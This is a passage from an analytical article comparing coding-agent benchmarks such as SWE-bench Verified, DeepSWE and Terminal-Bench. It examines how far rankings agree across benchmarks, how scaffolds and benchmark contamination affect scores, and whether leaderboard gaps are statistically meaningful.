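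Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case. Vals AI measured it at 66.6% on Verified, while VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) reports 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. The article suggests that familiar tasks had inflated such models' scores, though harder tasks alone could also explain the drop.

### Models of the same age

The ten models in the NVIDIA paper differ by as much as 42 points on Verified, but developers usually choose between models with much closer scores. DeepSWE offers a fairer test of that choice. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five languages, and it checks what the finished code does instead of looking for a particular implementation. Each model attempts every task four times using mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold Vals AI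 also used for nearly all its results on Verified.

Datacurve's launch page, *DeepSWE: Measuring frontier coding agents*, listed twelve models in May 2026. Eleven of them clearly match an entry on Vals AI's page, and those eleven came out within about six months of each other. Differences in age and scaffold should therefore matter little.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 70% |
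| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.8% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4% | 32% |
| GLM 5.1 | 76.4% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 5% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 73.0% | 24% |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.58, well below the figures for the ten models above. It is also sensitive to which models are included. Removing Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounts for almost half of the disagreement, would raise it to 0.78. Adding Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 88.6% on Verified and, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, 58% on DeepSWE, would raise it to 0.67.

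Chance explains some of this. All eleven models score within ten points of each other on Verified, and seven score between 75.0% and 78.8%. A score in that range would typically shift by about two points if the evaluator replaced the 500 tasks with another 500 of the same kind. Verified therefore can't reliably rank those seven, and even a benchmark that measured exactly the same ability would not reproduce its ranking.

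Chance is a less convincing explanation for the differences between companies. All three Google models rank lower on DeepSWE than on Verified, while GPT-5.4 and its Mini version rank higher and GPT-5.5 leads both lists. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than a point apart on Verified but 46 points apart on DeepSWE. These differences look more like "Claudiness", meaning that different companies' models are good at different things. The evaluators also used different settings for how long models could reason, which could favour some companies' models. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran at medium effort, but GPT-5.4 ran at one of its highest settings.

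Two models with nearly the same total can also differ on short and long tasks. In Vals AI's results on Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 80.0%. Gemini solved 90% of the 194 tasks that should take an engineer less than 15 minutes, compared with 84% for Sonnet. But Sonnet did better on the 42 tasks that should take one to four hours, solving 76% to Gemini's 52%. Sonnet could therefore score well above Gemini on a benchmark made up mostly of longer tasks, although 42 tasks is a small sample.

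### The latest scores

Newer models have even fewer results in common. Vals AI has stopped running Verified on new models because the leading scores are nearly tied. Its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page covers slightly newer models. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports SWE-rebench scores for February 2026, when the benchmark had 57 new tasks from 46 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares scaffolds on the original version of that benchmark. The latest DeepSWE figures come from *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, in which Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the DeepSWE leaderboard with their own benchmark.

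| Benchmark | Date | Scaffold | Selected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 September 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) 96.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2026 | Terminus 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 56.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 51.4%, GPT-5.4 50.5% |
| SWE-rebench | February 2026 tasks | its own | Claude Opus 4.6 65.3%, GPT-5.2 64.4%, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 62.8% |
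| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1 October 2026 | Terminus 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 87.6%, GPT-6 Astra 87.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 4 October 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all 71.4–72.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | October 2026 | – | Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, SWE-2 23.9% |

The benchmarks' rankings agree most closely at the very top. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra hold the first two places on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, a set of 100 tasks that experienced engineers wrote for codebases they know, Opus scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. But the two models' results on individual tasks correlated only moderately. On 14 of the 100 tasks, their scores were at least 40 points apart, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

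The two benchmarks agree less on models below the top two. On DeepSWE, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash are within a point of the two leaders. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Gemini scored 40.0% and DeepSeek 32.5%, far behind Opus and Astra, and DeepSeek fell from third place to sixth of seven. Vrdoljak and colleagues caution that the benchmarks use different scaffolds, tasks and scoring methods. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, while DeepSWE counts only complete successes. Differences in rank also mean little when DeepSWE scores are less than a point apart, so the change in how far DeepSeek is ahead of or behind other models is more informative than its drop in rank.

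Three of the seven models in that study also appear in Vals AI's results for Verified, and their order is exactly reversed:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 85.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 40.0% |

Grok and Qwen scored too close together on ExpertCrowd-SWE to rank, but Gemini's lead over Qwen is larger than chance would easily explain. Some of Grok's deficit comes from rules that cap or cancel the score for changes a maintainer would reject, but Gemini would still lead without those rules. Verified was therefore a poor guide to the order of these three models, even though their scores on it differed by up to 15 points. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

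The order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also depends on the benchmark. Opus led by six points on Verified, but GPT-5.5 led by twelve on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 also leads on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 73.2% to 70.0%, and on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 83.4% to 78.9%, where each model used its own company's scaffold. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so these leads amount to three or four tasks each, but both agree with the DeepSWE result.

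The SWE-rebench results are harder to interpret. Seven of its models also have Verified scores, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is only about 0.4. But six of the seven are within five points of each other on SWE-rebench, and 57 tasks are too few to separate them. The clearest difference is for MiniMax M2.5, which beat GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on Verified but finished at least six points behind both on SWE-rebench's newer tasks.

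Even on a single benchmark, the ranking of models can depend on the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety ran models on SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus 2, which gives a model only a command line, and found Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4, 56.7% to 50.5%. The models' developers reported scores with GPT-5.4 ahead, 57.7% to 53.4%. The Center found that OpenAI's models did better with Codex, the company's own scaffold, by as much as 25 points for GPT-5. But on SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 did worse with Codex than with mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% to 82.6%.

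When two leaderboards disagree about models that are a few points apart, differences in scaffolds are therefore as plausible an explanation as differences in tasks. Small gaps can also depend on which tasks were sampled. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, rerunning the agents on the same tasks moved scores by less than two points either way, but choosing a different sample of 100 tasks could move them by about three to five and a half points. Leaderboards that report only the variation between reruns make their rankings look more certain than they are.

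### Short coding tests as predictors

Before agent benchmarks, researchers mostly measured coding ability with short tasks. Models write small functions in HumanEval and MBPP, and solve programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench. In CRUXEval, they predict what a piece of code will output, or find an input that would produce a given output. In RepoBench, they predict the next line in a file, given other files from the same project.

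Yu and colleagues examined whether these tests can predict how well a model will eventually perform as a coding agent. They gave the tests to the base versions of the ten models, before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, and compared those scores with the finished models' scores as agents.

| Short test, taken by the base model | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
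|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | -0.39 | -0.57 |
| MBPP | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| RepoBench | 0.83 | 0.51 |

With ten models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.65, positive or negative, to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only RepoBench and the output half of CRUXEval correlate that strongly with Verified, and no test correlates that strongly with Terminal-Bench. HumanEval scores therefore didn't help predict which models would make good agents, but their negative correlations are too weak to show that a high score is a bad sign.

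Yu and colleagues suggest that the results are poor because the base models' scores fall in narrow ranges. On MBPP, the base models all score between 67.2% and 86.0%, while the finished models range from 38.8% to 80.6% on Verified. A test is less able to distinguish models when they all get similar scores, as with the easier benchmark in the example above.

A narrow range of scores can't be the main explanation, because RepoBench was the best predictor and its range is even narrower, from 73.2% to 82.8%. A benchmark with a narrow range can still predict well if the differences within it are reliable and reflect the right skill. RepoBench requires a model to use code from several files, as a coding agent must, while writing a short function does not.

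The researchers caution that each finished model went through its own company's training and that the companies measured their scores with different scaffolds. The comparison also changes both the kind of test and the stage of training, so it doesn't show how well finished models' HumanEval scores would agree with their agent scores. As a partial check, Yu and colleagues put three of the base models through identical training. The resulting models ranked in the same order on Verified as the companies' finished versions, although each scored between seven and eleven points lower.

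A test closer to an agent's real work predicted scores better. The researchers took successful attempts by strong agents on DeepSWE and found the step at which the code first passed its tests. They showed each base model everything before that step and measured the probability it gave to the successful action. This probability correlated at 0.96 with the finished models' Verified scores and at 0.83 with their Terminal-Bench scores. These correlations are evidence that benchmarks can have much in common beyond their format, since the DeepSWE tasks were new and the base models could not yet work as agents.

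The same paper gives a reason for caution about such correlations, because it shows that a test can rank models well even when most of its questions are faulty. APTBench, an earlier set of multiple-choice tests for base models, includes questions about how an agent should handle an error. Yu and colleagues checked these questions, largely with automated review, and judged that 133 of the 147 either had no single correct answer or had one that differed from the answer key. For one question, about how a dataset was processed, the key's answer was to reinstall a piece of software. Scores on these questions still had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on Verified, perhaps because better models are also better at guessing what a question writer had in mind.

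## Whether lower scores elsewhere reflect lost familiarity or harder tasks

With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 Mini resolved 73% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 24% in DeepSWE. The lower score may be because the model learned about Verified's issues and repositories in training, which would not help with DeepSWE's newly written tasks, or because DeepSWE's tasks are harder. Program repair researchers never settled the same question about the newer bugs in Defects4J.

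Familiarity could mean remembering the fix for a particular issue or just knowing a project such as Django well. Researchers have tried to separate both from difficulty in three ways. Some test what a model can recall when it can't see the code. Others change how a task looks without changing the task itself, and others use tasks created after the model's training ended.

### Finding the file without seeing the code

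In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic an issue's text and the repository's name, and asked which file needed to change. An answer was correct if it matched any file in the developer's fix. The models had no access to the repository, so a correct path had to come from memory or a guess. On SWE-bench Verified, they were right 60–76% of the time.

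A model can score high on this test without memorization, because some issues mention the file and others make it easy to guess. The researchers therefore ran the same test on other tasks and repeated the analysis without issues that contained a path or an import statement. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the values in the paper's charts.

| Tasks | All issues | Issues without a path |
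|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same repositories | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized specific tasks and are also biased towards the benchmark's twelve repositories. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second. If the models knew those repositories unusually well, they should have done better on newer issues there than on issues from projects such as NumPy and pandas, but the results are about the same. However, the paper's text gives a range of 50–68% for the newer issues, while its chart shows 43–59%. The higher range, if correct, could reflect some bias towards the twelve repositories.

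The 17-point drop from Verified to newer issues from the same projects is the result most suggestive of lost familiarity. However, the researchers did not match the old and new issues for difficulty, so the files may have been harder to guess in the newer ones. Memorization isn't needed to explain the small difference between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks, because OpenAI had removed vaguely worded issues from Verified.

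Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the issue alone, and then with the issue and a list of every file path in the repository. Their comparison tasks came from SWE-rebench and from five popular Python projects in BeetleBox, a collection of bugs. The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet named at least one of the right files.

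| Tasks | Issue only | Issue and list of paths |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 39% | 82% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 30% | 70% |
| BeetleBox | 45% | 60% |

Given only the issue, the model did far better on Verified than on the January tasks. Once it also had the list of paths, the difference disappeared, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified. Much of the models' advantage on Verified therefore came from knowing which files exist. A coding agent can learn this by listing a directory, so remembering the files may save it a few steps without raising its resolve rate much. The gaps for BeetleBox and the September tasks did not close, although there were only 50 September tasks.

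Prathifkumar and colleagues put more weight on how often a model named every file in the fix. Given only the issue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 63% of the time on Verified and 12% on BeetleBox. But this comparison depends heavily on how many files each fix changes, which the researchers did not control for. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that more than 80% of Verified tasks need changes to only one file, so a model that names one correct file in those tasks has named them all. On BeetleBox, the model often found one file but not the rest, which suggests that fixes there usually involve several files.

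### Reproducing the fix

Recalling a file's location helps much less than recalling the fix. To test whether models could recall fixes, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the developer had changed and asked eight models to rewrite them. The models had the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. The researchers then measured how many of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the developer's version (a token is a word or part of a word).

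For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 29% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18% on newer issues from the same repositories and 14% on issues from other popular projects. For o3-mini, it was below 4% on all four sets. Memorization therefore seems to vary a lot between models, which could affect their ranking as well as their scores.

A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a high overlap could come from memory of the buggy version. Liang and colleagues checked whether the answers were closer to the buggy version or the fixed one. On Verified, the answers were slightly closer to the fixed version. On the newer issues, the answers of six of the eight models were closer to the buggy version. This is better evidence than overlap alone that the models had seen the fixes for the older tasks, though the differences were only a few percentage points.

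In another test, the models saw only the code just before each changed section and had to continue it. The share of Verified tasks in which a model reproduced at least one section exactly ranged from 12% (o3-mini) to 32% (Claude 4 Opus). The researchers did not run this test on newer tasks, so it is hard to tell how many matches were lucky guesses at short, predictable changes.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, revealed each Verified issue to a model in small pieces, from general to specific. After each piece, human experts checked whether the model had produced task details it had not yet been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, counting cases where it named only an affected file or function. Every model also produced part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks. This probe has no comparison with newer tasks either.

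These tests suggest that models recall the fix in detail on a minority of Verified tasks, perhaps a fifth to a third for the models most prone to it. The effect on scores should be smaller, because a model could have solved some of those tasks without recalling the fix.

A task can also be easy for a model that has never seen it, if the text the model receives contains the developer's solution. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that had passed the tests of the original SWE-bench. For about a third of them, the issue or the comments on it clearly outlined the solution.

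### Defects4J and SWE-bench on the same measure

Neural repair tools and language models may have seen the fixes in Defects4J too. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) applied one measure of memorization to both Defects4J and SWE-bench Lite. The researchers gave nine open models the start of a file with the bug fixed and checked whether the next five tokens matched the real file exactly. Common coding patterns make some matches likely in any file, so they also tested files from projects created in 2024, which the models had probably not seen.

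| Model | Defects4J | New Java projects | SWE-bench Lite | New Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen Multi 6B | 82% | 48% | 65% | 42% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 64% | 53% | 53% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 41% | 46% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 38% | 34% | 41% |

All nine models predicted Defects4J files better than new Java files. Only CodeGen Multi and Llama 3.1 70B predicted SWE-bench Lite files better than new Python files, and Llama's advantage was two points. By this measure, the models had memorized Defects4J more than SWE-bench Lite. CodeGen Multi could continue one of the fixed Defects4J files for a dozen lines, including the comments.

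Models evidently don't memorize everything in their training data. Ramos and colleagues found 80% of the Defects4J projects and 83% of the SWE-bench Lite projects in The Stack, a large public collection of code that several models trained on, yet the two benchmarks gave quite different results.

The findings for SWE-bench Lite may not apply to current coding agents. The models tested were small and dated from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers found that prediction accuracy rose with model size and the amount of training text. The measure also covers whole files, so it mostly reflects familiarity with a project's code rather than the fix.

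Anyone who tests a language model on Defects4J today has to deal with contamination as well as the benchmark's other peculiarities, but contamination can't explain the results of early tools such as Nopol.

### Disguising the repository

Recall tests measure what a model could use, but not whether it relies on that knowledge when it has the code in front of it. Chen and colleagues investigated this by changing the appearance of Verified tasks. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of changes:

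1. **Rewording the issue.** One language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that no requirement has been lost.
2. **Renaming.** The system replaces the project's own names for files, modules, classes and functions with invented ones. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. The agent sees only the new names, and the system translates its commands back before running them.
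3. **Reordering.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file, as far as the code's dependencies allow.
4. **Rewriting.** The code near the bug is rewritten to do the same thing in a different way, with the bug still in it.

The researchers reordered and rewrote only files or code that the developer's fix touches. They ran the tests to confirm that the changes had not broken working behaviour or removed the bug. The agent used mini-SWE-agent, and the results are averages over three disguised versions of each task.

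| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate fell further, by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its result doesn't represent the whole benchmark.

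Renaming had the largest effect on every model, and for DeepSeek it accounted for the entire drop. Rewording the issue did not change two of the models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points. The models therefore don't seem to depend on recognizing an issue's exact wording, though they may still recognize the problem it describes.

The agents also took many more steps, and spent over 80% of the extra steps exploring the repository. In one task, Django was overwriting a user-written method with one it generates. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display`, found the right file immediately and finished in 37 steps. In the disguised version, it took 217 steps to produce the same patch.

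The size of the drop may depend on how the researchers ran the models. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 46.8% on the original tasks, far below the 73.0% that Vals AI measured with the same scaffold, so the settings must have differed, perhaps in how long the model could reason. It averaged only 11 steps per task, and an agent that explores so little may depend more on familiar names. DeepSeek, which lost the least, took 46 steps on the original tasks and 100 on the disguised ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's drop might be smaller with Vals AI's settings.

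### Did the disguise make the tasks harder?

A programmer who had never seen Django could guess that `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. Renaming could therefore hurt even a model that had no memory of Django.

Chen and colleagues tested whether disguising the repositories made tasks harder, using 110 SWE-rebench tasks that postdate GPT-5.4 Mini's release. The model resolved 17.27% of them with the original repositories and the same share with the disguised ones. They concluded that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder to solve.

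The unchanged score is only mild evidence that renaming is harmless on unfamiliar code, because it comes from one model and 19 solved tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4 Mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the repositories were disguised. A proportional drop on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, and chance could hide part of it. If ten of the 110 tasks were borderline, with a 50% chance of success each time, two runs on identical repositories would typically differ by about two tasks. The tasks the model solved were also probably among the easiest, and may have been easy enough for it to solve under any disguise.

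The amount of work the agent did is more informative, because it reflects all 110 tasks and not just the 19 it solved.

| GPT-5.4 Mini | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per task, Verified | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| Steps per task, newer tasks | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Input tokens per task, Verified | 66,000 | 234,000 |
| Input tokens per task, newer tasks | 144,000 | 175,000 |

The new names increased the agent's steps by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. If the names were confusing in themselves, the increase should have been large on both. The original Verified tasks needed unusually little exploration, and with the new names they took about as many steps as the newer tasks. We would expect this if the model was already familiar with Verified's repositories.

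Chen and colleagues noticed that, among the newer tasks, the extra work was greater in old, widely used projects. The fixes for these tasks were written after the model's release, so it can't have memorized them. This suggests that familiarity with the project itself matters.

### Changes that add difficulty or remove information

A lower score on an altered benchmark may reflect harder tasks rather than lost familiarity. In their altered version of Verified, Li and colleagues preserved what the programs do but made the code harder to follow. They routed a direct import through four extra layers, renamed the file that needed fixing, placed similar-looking decoys nearby, and moved constants into separate data files.

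In Li and colleagues' study, the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8% on the altered version of the project, while the number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13. A programmer who had never seen the project would also find the altered version harder, and the study had no comparison with newer tasks, so it doesn't establish that lost familiarity caused the 17-point drop.

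A follow-up experiment suggests that the extra complexity was a large part of the problem. The researchers removed one link from an import chain and asked the agent to restore it. GPT-5 succeeded in 11% of cases on its own and in 82% when it received a description of how the files were connected. Li and colleagues interpret this gap as a weakness in reasoning across files. Such a weakness could well hurt agents in large, complicated codebases, whether or not they had seen the code before.

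The changes affected the models' ranking much less than their scores. The rankings on the original and altered benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of 0.88.

Agents can also score lower because they receive less information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had made to coding agents. About 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link, compared with 7% of the issues in Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Issues in those benchmarks usually also include details such as steps to reproduce the bug or the behaviour the user wants. The researchers rewrote 381 tasks from the two benchmarks to resemble the real requests, without changing the code or tests.

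Seven models scored an average of 6.4 points lower on the rewritten tasks. Separate experiments showed that missing information was the main cause. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by about eight points, while steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining the reason for the request helped by up to seven points. A casual writing style had small effects that varied by model. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that rewording an issue hardly matters.

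Some of the 6.4-point drop may occur because the hidden tests still require the developer's fix when a short request allows several reasonable ones. An agent working with a real user could ask which one they want. The drop is therefore a reason to expect lower success on short requests, but it is not evidence that models had memorized the original issues.

### Tasks newer than the model

The third approach leaves the code unaltered and uses tasks whose fixes didn't exist when the model was trained, so the model can't have memorized them. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compared seven open models on Verified and on newly collected tasks, using the same simple scaffold throughout and running each model five times.

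| Model | Verified | January 2025 tasks | March–April 2025 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

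Every model did worse on the newer tasks, and the two DeepSeek models scored 13 to 18 points lower on the March–April tasks than on Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores.

But the two benchmarks also differ in quality. Unlike Verified, SWE-rebench uses a language model to rate the quality of its tasks, and when the researchers checked its ratings of whether tests were fair, only 67% matched the human labels. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores even without contamination.

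Comparing older and newer tasks within one benchmark avoids this problem, because the same process produced them all. If contamination had a large effect, scores should drop on tasks created after a model's training ended. Of the 13 models tested, only GPT-4.1 scored noticeably lower on tasks from March–April than on tasks from January (26.7% versus 31.1%). But the two periods are close together, and for several of the models both probably fall after training ended, so the lack of a general decline is weak evidence against a large effect.

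SWE-bench-Live covers a longer period, with 1,319 issues from January 2024 to April 2025. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) found that the same combination of agent and model did worse on it than on SWE-bench, and suggested that models may be overfitting to the older benchmark. Yet when they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold, its resolve rate stayed fairly stable from the oldest issues to the newest. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, the model's training data ends in November 2024, so it could have included most of the issues. But the model did not do clearly better on these than on issues from 2025.

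Just being online before training ended apparently gave a task little advantage, so the lower scores on SWE-bench-Live must have another cause. Its tasks may be harder, and an automated process prepared them without the human screening that Verified had. Many of its 93 projects may also be less familiar to models than Django.

Another possibility is that the same SWE-bench fix appears many times in a model's training data, because the tasks are older and people have copied and discussed them as a benchmark since 2023. That would fit the tests by Liang and colleagues, in which models recalled more about Verified than about newer issues from the same projects.

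### How much of the gap each cause explains

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini with the same scaffold on three sets of tasks, so their results allow a rough estimate of how much of its lower score on newer tasks is due to lost familiarity. The model resolved 46.8% of the original Verified tasks, 35.6% of the disguised versions and 17.3% of the newer tasks. Disguising the tasks lowered the score by 11.2 points, just under two fifths of the 29.5-point gap between the original Verified tasks and the newer ones. The model still resolved the disguised tasks at about twice the rate of the newer ones.

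The remaining 18 points probably come mostly from harder or less carefully checked tasks. The estimate that lost familiarity accounts for two fifths of the drop is too high if renaming makes code harder for any reader to understand, and too low if the model still recognized some of the renamed tasks. The score on the newer tasks could also easily differ by several points with another sample of 110.

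Scores fall even further between Verified and DeepSWE, by 49 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. In the experiments on the whole of Verified, removing familiar cues never lowered a model's score by more than about 11 points. No one has repeated those experiments with the strongest models, which may have memorized more but also explore more thoroughly. Unless the strongest models depend on familiar cues much more than the ones tested, most of their drop on DeepSWE comes from harder tasks. Coding agents therefore do overfit to benchmarks in the strict sense, but overfitting probably accounts for the smaller part of the gaps between published scores.

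Familiarity with the tasks can still affect rankings when models have similar scores. GPT-5.4 Mini led GPT-5.1 by about two points on the original Verified tasks but finished slightly behind it on the disguised ones. Neither difference is large enough to be sure which model is better, but the change between them is as large as many of the leads on current leaderboards.

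## Whether a gain on one benchmark carries over to another

When a change to a coding agent raises its SWE-bench Verified score by two points, the agent has solved ten more of the 500 tasks. The gain may be luck, or it may come from a better model, a better scaffold, or a higher limit on how much text the agent can process. Even if the change does help with GitHub issues in Python projects, it may not improve the agent's score on a different benchmark.

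### Is the gain larger than chance?

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two agents that have attempted the same tasks. It uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved, since the others don't favour either agent. For example, if agents A and B attempt 100 tasks, of which both solve 70 and neither solves 20, the test uses only the remaining ten.

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Scores of A and B | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
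|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 77% and 73% | 34% |
| 9 | 1 | 79% and 71% | 2% |

If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Ten tosses give a 7–3 split or a more uneven one about a third of the time, so a four-point lead like this is weak evidence of a real difference. A 9–1 split or a more uneven one occurs only 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for treating a difference as real. The test works equally well for comparing one agent before and after a change.

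The maintainers of SWE-bench publish which tasks each leaderboard entry solved, so *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could apply the test without running any models. Its data include 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified, from 2023 to 2025. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their results differ only on the remaining 164.

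Liu and colleagues compared adjacent entries in the top thirty using McNemar's test and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. In a typical pair, about 61 tasks were solved by only one of the two entries, but their totals differed by just one task. With 61 such tasks, a lead has to be about 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, to be significant.

Some of the thirty entries are better than others, though. When the researchers compared every pair in the top thirty, 194 of the 435 pairs differed significantly, or 41 after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Neighbouring entries are easier to separate on the full SWE-bench test set, where 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. That set has 2,294 tasks, and its entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, with neighbours typically 42 tasks apart. On Verified, the leaders are so close that separating a typical pair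 of neighbours near the top would take roughly 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

The leading entries may solve the same tasks because their models memorized the same fixes. Older fixes have had more time to spread online, but Liu and colleagues found no link between a task's year and the share of the top ten that solved it. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because all the tasks date from 2023 or earlier and the models behind the 2025 entries could have been trained on any of them. Difficulty explains at least part of the overlap. Human annotators had estimated that 49% of the 285 shared successes would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 shared failures.

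Each published entry also reports only one run, so the results don't show how much scores vary by chance. In *SERA*, a paper on a method for training coding agents, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) ran each evaluation on Verified three times and got standard deviations of up to two points. A two-point gain in a single run could therefore disappear in the next. None of this casts doubt on the long-term rise in scores, from a handful of tasks solved in 2023 to nearly 400, but a new record that beats the old one by a task or two is no evidence that the newer agent is better.

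### How much comes from the scaffold

Liu and colleagues also tried to sort the entries by model and scaffold, but only 61 of the 134 identified a single model clearly enough. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the best and worst scaffolds were typically 15.6 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 points, compared with 8.8 points across the entire top thirty.

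The ranking of some scaffolds also changed with the model. Agentless takes a model through fixed stages, such as finding the faulty code, editing it and choosing between patches. The order of Agentless and another scaffold, EPAM AI/Run, reversed when both switched between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the gap between them shifted by about 15 points. An improvement to a scaffold can therefore fail to carry over to another model even on the same 500 tasks.

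The leaderboard can't show how much of these differences the scaffolds caused, because each team chose its own model and scaffold, and some put in far more work than others. The same scaffold also changes over time. Three entries that combined EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

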